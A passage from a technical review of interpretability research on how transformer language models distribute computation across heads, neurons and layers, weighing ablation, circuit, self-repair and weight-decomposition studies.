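$$\phi = \alpha \, u^\top W_O v.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the amount of attention, $v$ is the information the head takes from that position, $W_O$ converts it into a change to the residual stream, and $u$ is the direction in the stream that raises the answer's logit. In the paper's illustration, a head with attention 0.30 scores about 0 because its output is irrelevant to the answer, while a head with attention 0.08 scores 1.3. The researchers add up the scores for the relevant sentence and subtract the average contribution from an equally long stretch of the remaining text. Heads that would raise the answer's logit regardless of the sentence's content therefore score low.

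They tested the ranking by ablation, replacing each head's query vector (which determines where it attends) with an average. The intact Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 on ROUGE-L, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well an answer matches the reference. Ablating the top five heads lowered this to 0.321, and ablating the top 50 lowered it to zero. Ablating 50 heads chosen by an earlier method lowered it only to 0.292, and ablating random heads made little difference. In five of the six models, ablating 50 heads brought the score close to zero.

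The method picks heads that raise the answer's logit, so removing them could hurt performance for that reason alone. To test this, Gema and colleagues also ablated heads that raised the logit mostly from other parts of the text, and performance barely changed. Without the heads the method picked, the models could still do arithmetic and recall facts from training, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MuSiQue, another test that requires retrieval, fell from 0.55 to 0.08.

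Fifty heads are about 4% of the 1,152 in Qwen3-8B. The top five, a tenth of the group, account for a fifth of the loss, so the work isn't confined to one or two of them. Gema and colleagues themselves describe the heads as important collectively. When they ranked heads individually by activation patching, only two of the top ten in Qwen3-8B were the same. (Heads in these models also share some of their parts, an arrangement called grouped-query attention, so they are not fully independent units.)

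The highest-scoring heads are mostly in late layers in the Qwen3 models and Gemma-3-27B, but span a wider range of layers in Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-3.1-32B. The results support the claim that computation is concentrated in a few layers in some models. They only weakly contradict the claim that it is spread out within those layers, because 50 heads in a band of late layers could mean several important heads in each layer.

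### Neurons for different kinds of reasoning

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for important MLP neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem came in two versions with different answers. "The keys on the table", for example, should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". They estimated the importance of neuron $i$ as

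$$a_i = (z_i - z_i')\,g_i,$$

where $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are its activations on the two versions and $g_i$ is the gradient, which measures how strongly the model's preference for the right answer responds to a small change in the neuron. A neuron scores high only if it distinguishes the two versions and also influences the answer.

For each task, the researchers took the top 0.1% of neurons and replaced their activations while the model did other tasks. Accuracy on tasks from the same domain fell by 18 to 26%, depending on the model, while accuracy on tasks from other domains fell by only 2 to 4%. Language neurons were the most selective. Replacing their activations reduced accuracy by 20% on other language tasks and by under 0.5% elsewhere. For social reasoning neurons, the difference was smaller (8% against 2%) and not statistically significant.

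This is good evidence that some neurons matter much more for one kind of task than for others. The size of the drops is harder to interpret, because the replacement values came from the version of the problem with the other answer, so the altered neurons supported a wrong answer. When the researchers used average activations in Qwen2.5-32B instead, the drop within formal reasoning shrank from 33 points to 8, and the drop within physical reasoning shrank from 15 points to 2. Most of the damage seems to have come from the misleading signal, and much less from losing what the neurons normally contribute. The drops were still larger within domains than between them, so the neurons are selective.

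Also, the top 0.1% is not a small number of neurons. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers of 27,648 neurons, so 0.1% is about 1,770 neurons, or about 55 per layer if they were all in the upper half of the model. Replacing the top 5% instead of the top 0.1% increased this model's average drop across the four domains from 18 points to 43, although the larger set was less selective.

The neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers, though some language neurons were also in early layers. This loosely supports the claim that computation is concentrated in a few layers, although the neurons occupied a band of layers rather than a few. The result rules out an equal division of work among a layer's neurons, but it doesn't show that a handful of them do most of the work. Computation could therefore still be spread out within layers, in the sense defined earlier.

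### Three neurons that can break a model

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) make the most extreme case for concentration. They added noise to the inputs of 21 open models and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They then set neurons to zero in rank order, one more at a time, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

In Qwen2.5-72B, this took three neurons. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10 to about 22,400, and the model scored zero on all seven benchmarks, which included mathematics, programming and following instructions. The other models needed between 3 and 45 neurons. Most of these critical neurons were in the outer layers, in the part of the MLP that returns its result to the residual stream. (Qin and colleagues count over 1.1 billion neurons in Qwen2.5-72B, but its 80 layers have 29,568 MLP neurons each, or about 2.4 million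 altogether. Their "neurons" may not be the same units as those in other studies.)

Such general damage, like that from losing the first layer, does not show where the model performs any particular task. Han et al. and Gema et al. have stronger evidence about particular abilities because they checked that other abilities remained intact.

The size of the collapse is a reason for caution. With four neurons set to zero, Llama-3.2-1B had a perplexity of 1.6 million. This is much worse than random guessing, since a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, about 128,000 for Llama 3 models. A model that only lacked information should not be so confidently wrong, so zero ablation probably gave later layers unfamiliar input.

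Qin and colleagues argue that the critical neurons are not just numerical outliers, because the collapse was the same in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic. This rules out rounding errors, but a neuron with an unusually large, constant activation would pass the same test. Mean ablation would better test whether these neurons carry information.

The researchers also tested every combination of the four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. Removing any one raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and removing any three raised it to at most 24.9. If we measure damage by the logarithm of perplexity, the superadditivity ratio for all four is about 126. The neurons look more like backups for each other, since any one of the four can keep the model working. Qin and colleagues instead describe a tightly coupled circuit in which each neuron depends on the others, but removing one neuron should break such a circuit.

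So a very small set of neurons can be indispensable to the whole model. This contradicts the claim that computation is spread out within layers, for whatever general function those neurons perform, but it tells us little about how a layer distributes the computation behind a particular behaviour.

### Many circuits for one task

If a small circuit carries out a task, different searches should find roughly the same one. Chen and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small, which has about 32,500 edges, meaning connections from one component's output to another's input. They looked for sets of edges that could do the indirect-object task with all other edges set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges.

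They found one set with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289, both of which produced the right name every time. The sets shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is above chance but very small. After twenty such searches, only 11 edges were common to all the sets. Other methods were unstable even without a penalty. One produced different circuits depending on the order in which it went through the heads of a layer, and another gave different results when the researchers changed only the names in the prompts.

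Chen and colleagues attribute this to the way contributions add up in the residual stream. Suppose, for example, that ten edges each contribute 1 logit to the right answer, and the model gives that answer whenever the total is at least 3. Any three edges are then sufficient, which makes 120 different sufficient sets of three, and no single edge is necessary. A researcher who found one of these sets might conclude that only those three edges matter, although all ten contribute equally.

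If this explanation is right, small circuits can exist even when computation is widely distributed, so finding one is weak evidence against the claim that computation is spread out within layers. The result also casts doubt on the claim that computation is concentrated in a few layers. The two sets were more alike in the early layers but used the middle layers quite differently, so the task may not depend on any particular middle layers.

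One reply is that the test was too easy. A set of edges passed if it made the right name more likely than the wrong one, even if it made both very unlikely. Chen and colleagues found a path of just three edges, from the input through the first MLP and one late head to the output, that chose correctly 86.7% of the time by itself. With another search method, they required circuits to reproduce the model's full output distribution instead of just the right choice. The lowest overlap between circuits from different runs then rose from 6% to 34%. They attribute the increase to edges that the model needs for its output in general rather than for this task. It could equally be that fewer sets of edges can pass a stricter test.

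It's also doubtful whether the intact model uses both sets as separate mechanisms. When the researchers removed only the first set, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly below chance, even though 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 edges remained. The second set evidently couldn't do the task there, either because it needed the edges it shared with the first or because the rest of the model interfered. The search may have assembled some circuits that work in isolation but that the model doesn't normally rely on. This weakens the evidence for several independent mechanisms, but proponents of the circuit view still have to explain why their methods find different circuits.

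### One circuit for many tasks

A circuit for addition should also matter more for addition than for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each example, they picked the 10% of units that seemed most important. For each task, they kept the units picked in at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the units, and once with single neurons.

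| | Heads and whole MLPs | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 89% | 4% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The circuits of heads and MLPs were similar for every example of a task, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, in line with Han and colleagues' results, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. A second way of estimating importance gave the same contrast, with differences of 5.4 points for heads and MLPs and 26.8 points for neurons. But which heads and MLPs were in a circuit depended more on the method than on the task. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their components, while the first method's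 circuits for different tasks shared 56%.

Some of the overlap between tasks is probably unavoidable. Gemma-2-2B has 234 heads and MLPs, so the top 10% is 23 components. MLPs made up over 90% of the circuits that the first method found in the Gemma models, and Gemma-2-2B has only 26 MLPs. Two circuits that each include most of those MLPs are bound to share many of them.

This is also evidence against the claim that computation is concentrated in a few layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs, so half of the layers had an MLP in every circuit. The evidence is limited, because a rule that always takes the top 10% will include many components even if the first few do nearly all the computation. The neuron results contradict the circuit view's claim that a small, stable set of units does a task, so they favour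 the claim that computation is spread out within layers.

Li and Subramani offer several replies in defense of circuits. The shared MLPs may do things that every task needs, such as converting tokens into a useful form. Two tasks may also use different features within the same head or MLP because of superposition. But in Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features were no more specific than neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent, so using finer units didn't solve the problem there. Models may also reuse the same operations for many tasks. The shared components would then be worth studying in their own right, but they wouldn't explain what is particular to addition.

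Some components seem specific to one task. When Li and Subramani removed only the components in addition's circuit that weren't in another task's, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25% on average. None of the other five tasks gave such a clear result. Gema and colleagues' retrieval heads are also specific, since models could still do arithmetic without them. Their method subtracts what a head contributes from the rest of the text, whereas Li and Subramani's rankings also pick up components that matter for everything. Circuits might therefore look more specific if researchers chose components by how much more they matter for one task than for others.

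## The view that work is spread over the depth of the network

Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, many layers can make small corrections to the same developing prediction, which researchers call iterative refinement or iterative inference. Suppose the right token ends up 6 logits ahead of its nearest rival. One layer could supply the whole lead, or each of 30 layers could supply 0.2 logits. In the second case, the effective number of layers is 30, and removing any one of them still leaves the right token 5.8 logits ahead. If most behaviours work this way, computation is not generally concentrated in a few layers.

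The model's provisional predictions appear to be refined from layer to layer. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that the top predictions in early layers are mostly very common tokens, and that later layers replace them with tokens that fit the context. But predictions could also change gradually if one early layer determined the answer and later layers only converted it into logits. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to intervene on the layers.

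### Running layers in the wrong order

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, kept the outer layers of a model in place and changed how the middle ones ran. They mainly used Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, which has 24. They did not retrain Llama 2, but BERT's standard tests include some further training, so it could partly adapt. From most to least harmful, the changes were:

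1. replacing every middle layer with a copy of the centre one
2. skipping the middle layers
3. running them in parallel, by giving them all the same input and averaging their outputs
4. running them in reverse order
5. running them in random order
6. running them in parallel and feeding the average back in several times.

The first result shows that the middle layers are not interchangeable, since repeating one of them was worse than having none. But the layers were still useful in the wrong order, so each can apparently perform much of its function without the exact input it received in training.

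Sun and colleagues suggest that looping helps because some layers only contribute after others have processed the input. A simpler explanation may be that looping makes up for updates shrunk by averaging. If $M$ layers receive the same input $h$ and layer $i$ adds $c_i$, averaging their outputs gives $h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_i c_i$, so the total update is $M$ times too small. This shrinkage would also explain why the best number of loops was roughly proportional to the number of parallel layers, and why running layers in parallel once did worse than reversing their order.

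Performance fell gradually as Sun and colleagues skipped larger blocks of layers, with no sudden drop at a particular layer, which suggests that many layers share the work. This is better evidence than tolerance for reordering, because if one middle layer did everything, its position among idle layers would hardly matter. However, the Llama 2 results are medians of five benchmarks, which could hide a sudden drop on one of them. Nearly all the changes hurt mathematics and abstract reasoning most, and running layers in parallel was especially bad for school word problems. Iterative refinement therefore seems to describe commonsense and word-prediction tasks better than calculation, for which Nepal and colleagues found critical layers.

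### Do later layers build on earlier ones?

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) examines whether deep models combine intermediate results into more complex ones or only make many small adjustments. Most of its experiments used ten GSM8K problems and Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers.

They first compared the size of each layer's update with the size of the residual stream it enters:

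$$\frac{\lVert c_l \rVert}{\lVert h_l \rVert},$$

where $h_l$ is the stream before layer $l$ and $c_l$ is what the layer adds. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. Some decline is to be expected, because the stream grows as layers add to it, but that would not explain such an abrupt drop.

The direction of the updates changed at about the same depth. Csordás and colleagues measured it by cosine similarity with the residual stream, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Apart from some early layers, updates in the first half of the network tended to point against the stream, which suggests that they remove information. Updates in the second half tended to point along it, strengthening what was already there.

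The researchers also skipped layers one at a time, because size and direction do not show whether a layer matters. They used Zhang and colleagues' formula, $D(s,l)$, to measure how much this changed the updates of later layers. Skipping a layer changed later updates considerably if it was in the first half of the network, but only a little if it was in the second. Layers in the second half were still about as important for the model's output as those in the first half. They seem to contribute to the prediction largely independently of each other.

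In another version, they skipped a layer only while the model processed the earlier tokens and looked for effects on the later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. So the model hardly uses the results of the other second-half layers when it processes later tokens. The logit lens also showed provisional predictions converging on the final one from about the middle of the network onwards.

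This is good evidence for iterative refinement in the second half of the model. It is also evidence against concentration, since many layers affect the output. But Csordás and colleagues scored each layer by its largest effect over all tokens and problems, so a layer scores high even if it matters for only one token in one problem. The computation for any single behaviour could still be concentrated in a few layers that differ from one token to the next.

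If models built complex results step by step, harder problems should also need deeper layers. To test this, the researchers calculated a depth score,

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l},$$

where $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later tokens. The score rises when later layers matter more. It did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems, nor with the number of facts that a question required the model to combine. In a simple arithmetic problem, the model needed information from all the tokens until about the middle layer and hardly used it afterwards, even for the last steps of the calculation.

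Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, and these models used more layers for later steps. A fixed use of depth is therefore not inherent to transformers.

### Are deeper models stretched versions of shallow ones?

Csordás and colleagues also compared two models of different depth, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 14B. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so the stream halfway through the smaller model best predicted the stream halfway through the larger one. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

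If they are right, the number of layers effectively used for a given job should grow in proportion to a model's depth, which is another reason to judge concentration relative to depth. But the maps compare only the contents of the residual streams, and two models could reach similar contents at similar relative depths through different computations. The comparison also covers only one pair of models.

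*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) confirms the main pattern, in which early layers combine features and later ones make minor refinements. It also finds that larger models show the same pattern over more layers. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that skipping late layers also has little effect on later computation in protein models. In ESM3, unlike the others, skipping layers in the first half has relatively small effects too.

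Qwen 3 32B is an exception among the language models. Csordás and colleagues found that its early layers barely build on each other's results from previous tokens. Instead, one layer gathers most of the information from earlier tokens at once, so the computation for that task seems to be concentrated in a single layer.

Work on making models smaller also gives mixed evidence. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) reports that Gromov and colleagues could remove up to half of the deeper layers from some models. Csordás and colleagues report that removing the layers barely affected results on a general knowledge test but did affect mathematics.

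### Layers that partly undo the previous one

Refinement can include a layer partly undoing the update of the layer before it. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the updates of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, a layer's update tended to point against that of the layer just before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two updates have the same length, the second cancels a fifth of the first. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and did not appear between layers further apart.

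To test whether the second layer responds to the first, the researchers changed how much of the first layer's update it received. Doubling that update made the second layer's own update point more strongly against it. Removing it made the second layer's update point towards what was missing, especially early in the model. The response was roughly linear between these two extremes.

The correction is also selective. The second layer almost completely cancels some directions in the first layer's update, while others become stronger. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, though they did not test this directly. If so, two layers may together perform one step, and counting the layers involved would overstate the number of separate contributions. The damage from removing one layer would also be harder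 to interpret, because the next layer's response changes too.

### How later layers make up for a missing one

This response to removal is an example of self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied it in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The name refers to the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

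They compared a layer's direct effect, meaning what it adds to the logit of the model's top prediction, with the total effect of ablating it. One might expect the total effect to be at least as large, because ablation also disturbs later layers. For most layers and prompts it was smaller. The researchers traced the difference as follows:

1. They ran the model normally and recorded the direct effect of every attention and MLP layer.
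2. They replaced the output of one attention layer, such as layer 18, with its output on another prompt. Averaged over 15 such replacements, its direct effect fell to about zero.
3. A later attention layer, layer 20 in their examples, then added more to the logit than before. Most other attention layers barely changed.
4. Some late MLPs had been lowering the same logit in the intact model. They now lowered it less, which made up for more of the loss.

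At middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logits. The attention response was more important after early ablations, while nearly all of the response to ablating layer 23 came from MLPs. At that layer, compensation explained 92% of the variance in how later direct effects changed. This figure measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the loss it restored.

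Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair of individual attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 logits and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

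Part of this repair comes from the normalisation step before the final logits, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so $S$ falls to a smaller value $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. With no other response from later layers, the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

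Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the removed head contributed 0.5. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the loss and the logit falls by only 0.21.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as only indicative. The figure may be a poor guide to how much rescaling affects the model's choice between tokens, because rescaling also raises the competing token's logit. If the correct token's logit was 3 higher than the competing token's, a 2% rescaling would add only 0.06 to the difference.

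### Backup or erasure?

When MLPs that had been lowering the logit weaken, it means something different from when an attention layer strengthens. Suppose a first layer adds 1 logit to the right answer. In one model, a second layer acts as a backup, adding 0.7 only if the first is missing. In another, the second layer performs erasure, always canceling 70% of what the first adds.

| | Damage with backup | Damage with erasure |
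|---|---|---|
| Remove the first layer | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Remove the second layer | 0 | −0.7 (the answer improves) |
| Remove both | 1 | 0.3 |

Backup and erasure both look like 70% self-repair when we remove the first layer. With backup, the first layer contributes 1 logit in the intact model, and ablation understates this because another layer can replace most of that contribution. With erasure, the two layers together contribute only 0.3 logits in the intact model, so an ablation score of 0.3 fairly measures the first layer's net effect. Only backup would mean that several layers can do the same work.

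Rushing and Nanda found erasure in individual neurons. When they ablated a head, the neurons in the final MLP that compensated for most of its loss were often ones that had been counteracting it. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The repair therefore seems concentrated for a given token, but different neurons did it on different text. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

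Ahmad and colleagues argue that most apparent self-repair is a kind of erasure that is already present before ablation. In their true-or-false task, they gradually weakened and then reversed the signal in the one or two neurons that mattered most to the verdict, and measured the contribution of later units. If a unit switches on only when the signal disappears, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. If it always opposes the signal by a fixed proportion, its contribution should follow a straight line:

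$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the dose, from 1 (intact) to −1 (fully reversed). The slope $\gamma_r$ is negative for a unit that opposes the signal and positive for one that passes it on. Of the 81 units the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The fitted lines also predicted the results at intermediate doses that the researchers had left out of the fit, so the units evidently respond in proportion.

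On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten later heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test also followed the rule, and all seven opposed the signal. This challenges the usual description of such heads as backups. However, they chose the units in their main experiment for promoting or suppressing words related to truth and falsity, so the share of units that opposes the signal may not be typical. That experiment also covers only one task.

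Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate would suggest. This may be because the tests were different. Ahmad and colleagues measured the gap between the logits for "true" and "false", which rescaling affects less than it affects a single logit, and they reversed the signal in a few neurons instead of replacing a whole head's output.

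There is also evidence for real backup. Rushing and Nanda report that the so-called backup heads in the indirect-object task copy names in other text even when nothing has been ablated. These heads also copied names when given the residual stream that the main name-copying heads normally receive. This fits iterative inference, since an earlier component may write into the stream that a name needs copying, and the first head able to copy it does so and removes the signal. If that head is missing, the signal remains for a later one.

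It is unclear why models develop self-repair, since they never lose components in normal use. McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and was an early suggested explanation. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one head increased with further training on the indirect-object task.

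### What this means for tests on single layers

When layers can largely compensate for one another, removing them one at a time may cause a lot of damage for only a few of them, even if many others do just as much work. The damage shows which layers are hard to replace, and these aren't necessarily the layers where most of the computation happens.

How much this distorts the effective number depends on how much repair varies between layers. If the rest of the model made up 70% of the loss from ablating each layer, all the measured losses would shrink by the same factor and the effective number would not change. But McGrath and colleagues found that repair varies with depth. Ablating early layers did a lot of damage even though their direct effects were small, while later layers compensated better for ablations in the middle of the model.

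Suppose 12 layers each contribute 10 points, so the true effective number of layers is 12. If repair offsets 70% of the loss for ten of the layers and none for the other two, the measured damages are ten 3s and two 10s, and the effective number falls to 8.6. Repair would have to offset 95% of the loss for those ten layers to bring the effective number down to about 3. Partial repair can therefore make computation look somewhat more concentrated than it is, but only nearly complete repair would make an even spread look like a few sharp peaks.

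That reply assumes a graded score such as logits. If a test measures accuracy instead, partial repair can look complete. If the right answer leads by 5 logits and a layer contributes 6 logits to that lead, removing the layer without repair makes the answer wrong. With 70% repair, the lead falls by only 1.8 logits and the answer stays right, so the layer appears to do nothing. Nepal and colleagues measured accuracy, so some layers that seemed unimportant may contribute more than their results suggest. The critical layers they found are still good evidence of work that the rest of the model could not replace.

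Self-repair is also noisy. Rushing and Nanda found that it varied widely between tokens for the same head, and that removing a head sometimes raised the correct logit. They also report, anecdotally, that previous-token and induction heads did not seem to be repaired at all. They argue that ablation can still identify the important components, because a few matter so much more than the rest that even a large error would not change which ones they are. This supports using ablation to find a circuit, where the researcher only has to decide which components to include, but gives less support for using it to measure concentration, which depends on how much each layer contributes. Averaging over many prompts would reduce the noise but would not correct for some layers being consistently easier to replace than others.

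## The view that modules cut across heads and layers

The three views so far describe a model's work in terms of layers, heads and neurons. Engineers build transformers from these units, but training does not specifically push each unit toward a single job. On a fourth view, a model's real functional parts, its modules, are patterns of weights or activity that span several heads or neurons, and perhaps several layers. If so, a computation could look distributed within a layer only because researchers measure it one head or neuron at a time.

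### Three features in two neurons

The main reason to expect this is superposition. A layer can store more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction, a pattern of activity over several neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three features, A, B and C, with directions 120 degrees apart, as in the table. When only A is active, both neurons have an activation of 0.71. This activity measures 1 along A's direction and −0.5 along B's and C's. If later layers discard negative readings, they recover A perfectly.

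| Feature | Activation of neurons 1 and 2 | Left without neuron 1 | Left without neuron 2 | Left without direction A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71, 0.71 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| B | −0.97, 0.26 | 7% | 93% | 75% |
| C | 0.26, −0.97 | 93% | 7% | 75% |

Ablating single neurons would give an effective number of 2 for feature A, the highest possible, and about 1.1 for feature B. But A and B are equally simple, since each is a single direction, and they differ only in how those directions line up with the neurons. Removing A's direction instead of a neuron eliminates A and leaves most of B and C.

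If A and B are active together, both readings fall to 0.5, so superposition works best for features that rarely occur together.

Attention layers might exhibit superposition, with many attention behaviours each spread over several heads. But a behaviour can be spread over several heads even in a layer with more heads than it needs, so finding one that is spread out does not prove superposition.

### Dividing up the weights

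Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, looked for functional parts in the weights themselves. They trained a small language model with four layers of six heads, then wrote each of its 24 weight matrices (six per layer) as a sum of simpler ones:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

Each term is called a subcomponent. It measures how far an input $x$ points along $v_c$ and adds that multiple of $u_c$ to the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can handle features in superposition.

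There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum. To choose one, the researchers trained the subcomponents together with a second network, which estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, from 0 to 1. The training penalised importance and required the model's output to stay nearly the same when unimportant subcomponents were partly or wholly removed, in any combination. The researchers tried both random combinations and ones an optimiser had chosen to disrupt the output as much as possible.

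Testing many combinations matters when the effects of subcomponents cancel. If one subcomponent adds 2 logits to an answer and another subtracts 2, removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removes them together could make both look irrelevant. This method also tests removing each one alone, which shifts the answer by 2 logits, so both count as important.

About 10,000 subcomponents ended up in use, and on average 205 of them mattered at any one token. Making eight times as many available hardly changed the number in use, so that number seems to depend more on the model than on the method's settings.

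However, the decomposition is far from exact. With only the important subcomponents, the model predicted text about as well as the original did 12% of the way through its training. The subcomponents also depended on the random starting point. When each $u$ or $v$ vector was matched to the closest one from another run, the average cosine similarity was only about 0.5, compared with 0.13 before training. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions, in which case there is no single correct list of its modules.

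### Parts that span attention heads

How much a head attends from one position to another depends on how well the query vector calculated at the first position matches the key vector calculated at the second. A layer's query matrix is made by stacking the query matrices of its heads, and its key matrix is made the same way. A subcomponent of either matrix could therefore have all its weight in one head or have it spread over several.

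Bushnaq and colleagues examined query and key subcomponents in the second layer. Most had some weight, however small, in all six heads, and none had all its weight in a single head. They call this only indirect evidence of distributed computation, because confirming it would require understanding what the subcomponents compute.

Attention to recent tokens provides stronger evidence. One head in the second layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several others do so to a lesser extent. A single pair of subcomponents, one for queries and one for keys, seems to produce this attention in all of these heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent made no noticeable difference.

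This result supports the fourth view well. A researcher who ablated heads one at a time would find that several attend to the previous token, and might call them redundant, but the behaviour is concentrated in one pair of subcomponents. The parts of the residual stream that the heads read from overlapped about as little as expected by chance, so the heads share a rule for where to attend but do not all move the same information.

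How the method counts parts may explain some of this. Suppose each of the six heads had its own previous-token rule, and all six rules read the same direction in the residual stream. Their matrices would add up to a single matrix of the form $uv^\top$. Because training penalises having many important subcomponents, it would favour representing all six rules with one subcomponent. Examples where only some of the rules matter could separate them, but both subcomponents in the pair matter at over 96% of tokens.

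Other behaviours involve fewer heads. One query subcomponent responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", and matters mainly when a word like "it" or "there" comes before the verb. Its weight is largest in one head, smaller in a second, and negligible in the other four. The head is a reasonable unit for studying this behaviour, even though the subcomponent technically spans all six.

Earlier work at Anthropic also suggests that attention behaviours are spread across heads. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues asked separately whether attention features are spread across the heads of a layer and whether they are spread across layers. They describe their results as preliminary.

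For the first question, they trained networks to imitate single layers of an 18-layer transformer using 100,000 features. Each feature picks up information at one token and moves it to others, using its own weighted mix of the original heads' attention patterns. One feature, for example, attends to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s.

They then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to imitate a layer as well as the unrestricted one did. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often linked seemingly unrelated tokens. Restricting a network rarely improves it, so some gap was expected, but this one is large. Jermyn and colleagues say the experiment moderately increased their confidence in superposition across heads.

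Several features often shared nearly the same mix of heads, and the features that performed induction relied mainly on heads already known to perform it. A group of heads may therefore act as one unit for many features. This is compatible with work being shared within a layer, but there could be far fewer separate mechanisms than features.

### Do modules also cross layers?

Each subcomponent belongs to one weight matrix, and each network that imitates attention replaces one layer, so neither method could have found a module that crosses layers. A decomposition fitted within each layer would split an induction circuit, for example, into two parts, so it cannot by itself show that computation stays inside layers.

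To address their second question, Jermyn and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on what the heads in layer 4 read from the residual stream, another on what the heads in layer 10 read, and a third on both together. At the same accuracy, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the other two combined. We would expect this reduction if the two layers used the same features, because separate autoencoders count every shared feature twice.

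The researchers consider this significant evidence that attention features cross layers. The overlap shows that the two layers share information, but not necessarily that they compute something together. Layer 10 may read the same feature as layer 4 only because that feature is still in the residual stream. The researchers chose these layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, which may have made the overlap larger than for most pairs of layers.

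After finding subcomponents, Bushnaq and colleagues can group them across layers by merging those that tend to matter at the same token. They rarely used these groups in their analysis. The procedure could also miss mechanisms such as induction, whose parts may operate at different tokens.

They got further by tracing how subcomponents influence each other on single prompts. After "The princess lost", their model correctly predicts "her", with a probability of 0.59. They found two main pathways to this answer:

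- At "princess", a subcomponent in the first layer's MLP responds to female names and words about women. Attention in the last layer carries this information to "lost", where it raises the probability of "her".
- At "lost", the third layer's MLP responds to the verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

When the researchers removed the subcomponent through which the last layer's attention promotes "her", the model's top prediction changed to "his". The first pathway therefore seems to be a real mechanism with parts at opposite ends of the network. But the two pathways are only a small part of the computation, since the full graph for this prediction contains 150 subcomponents. The graph for "The prince lost", which the model continues with "his", contains 160, and the two graphs share 95, including the ones that detect the verb.

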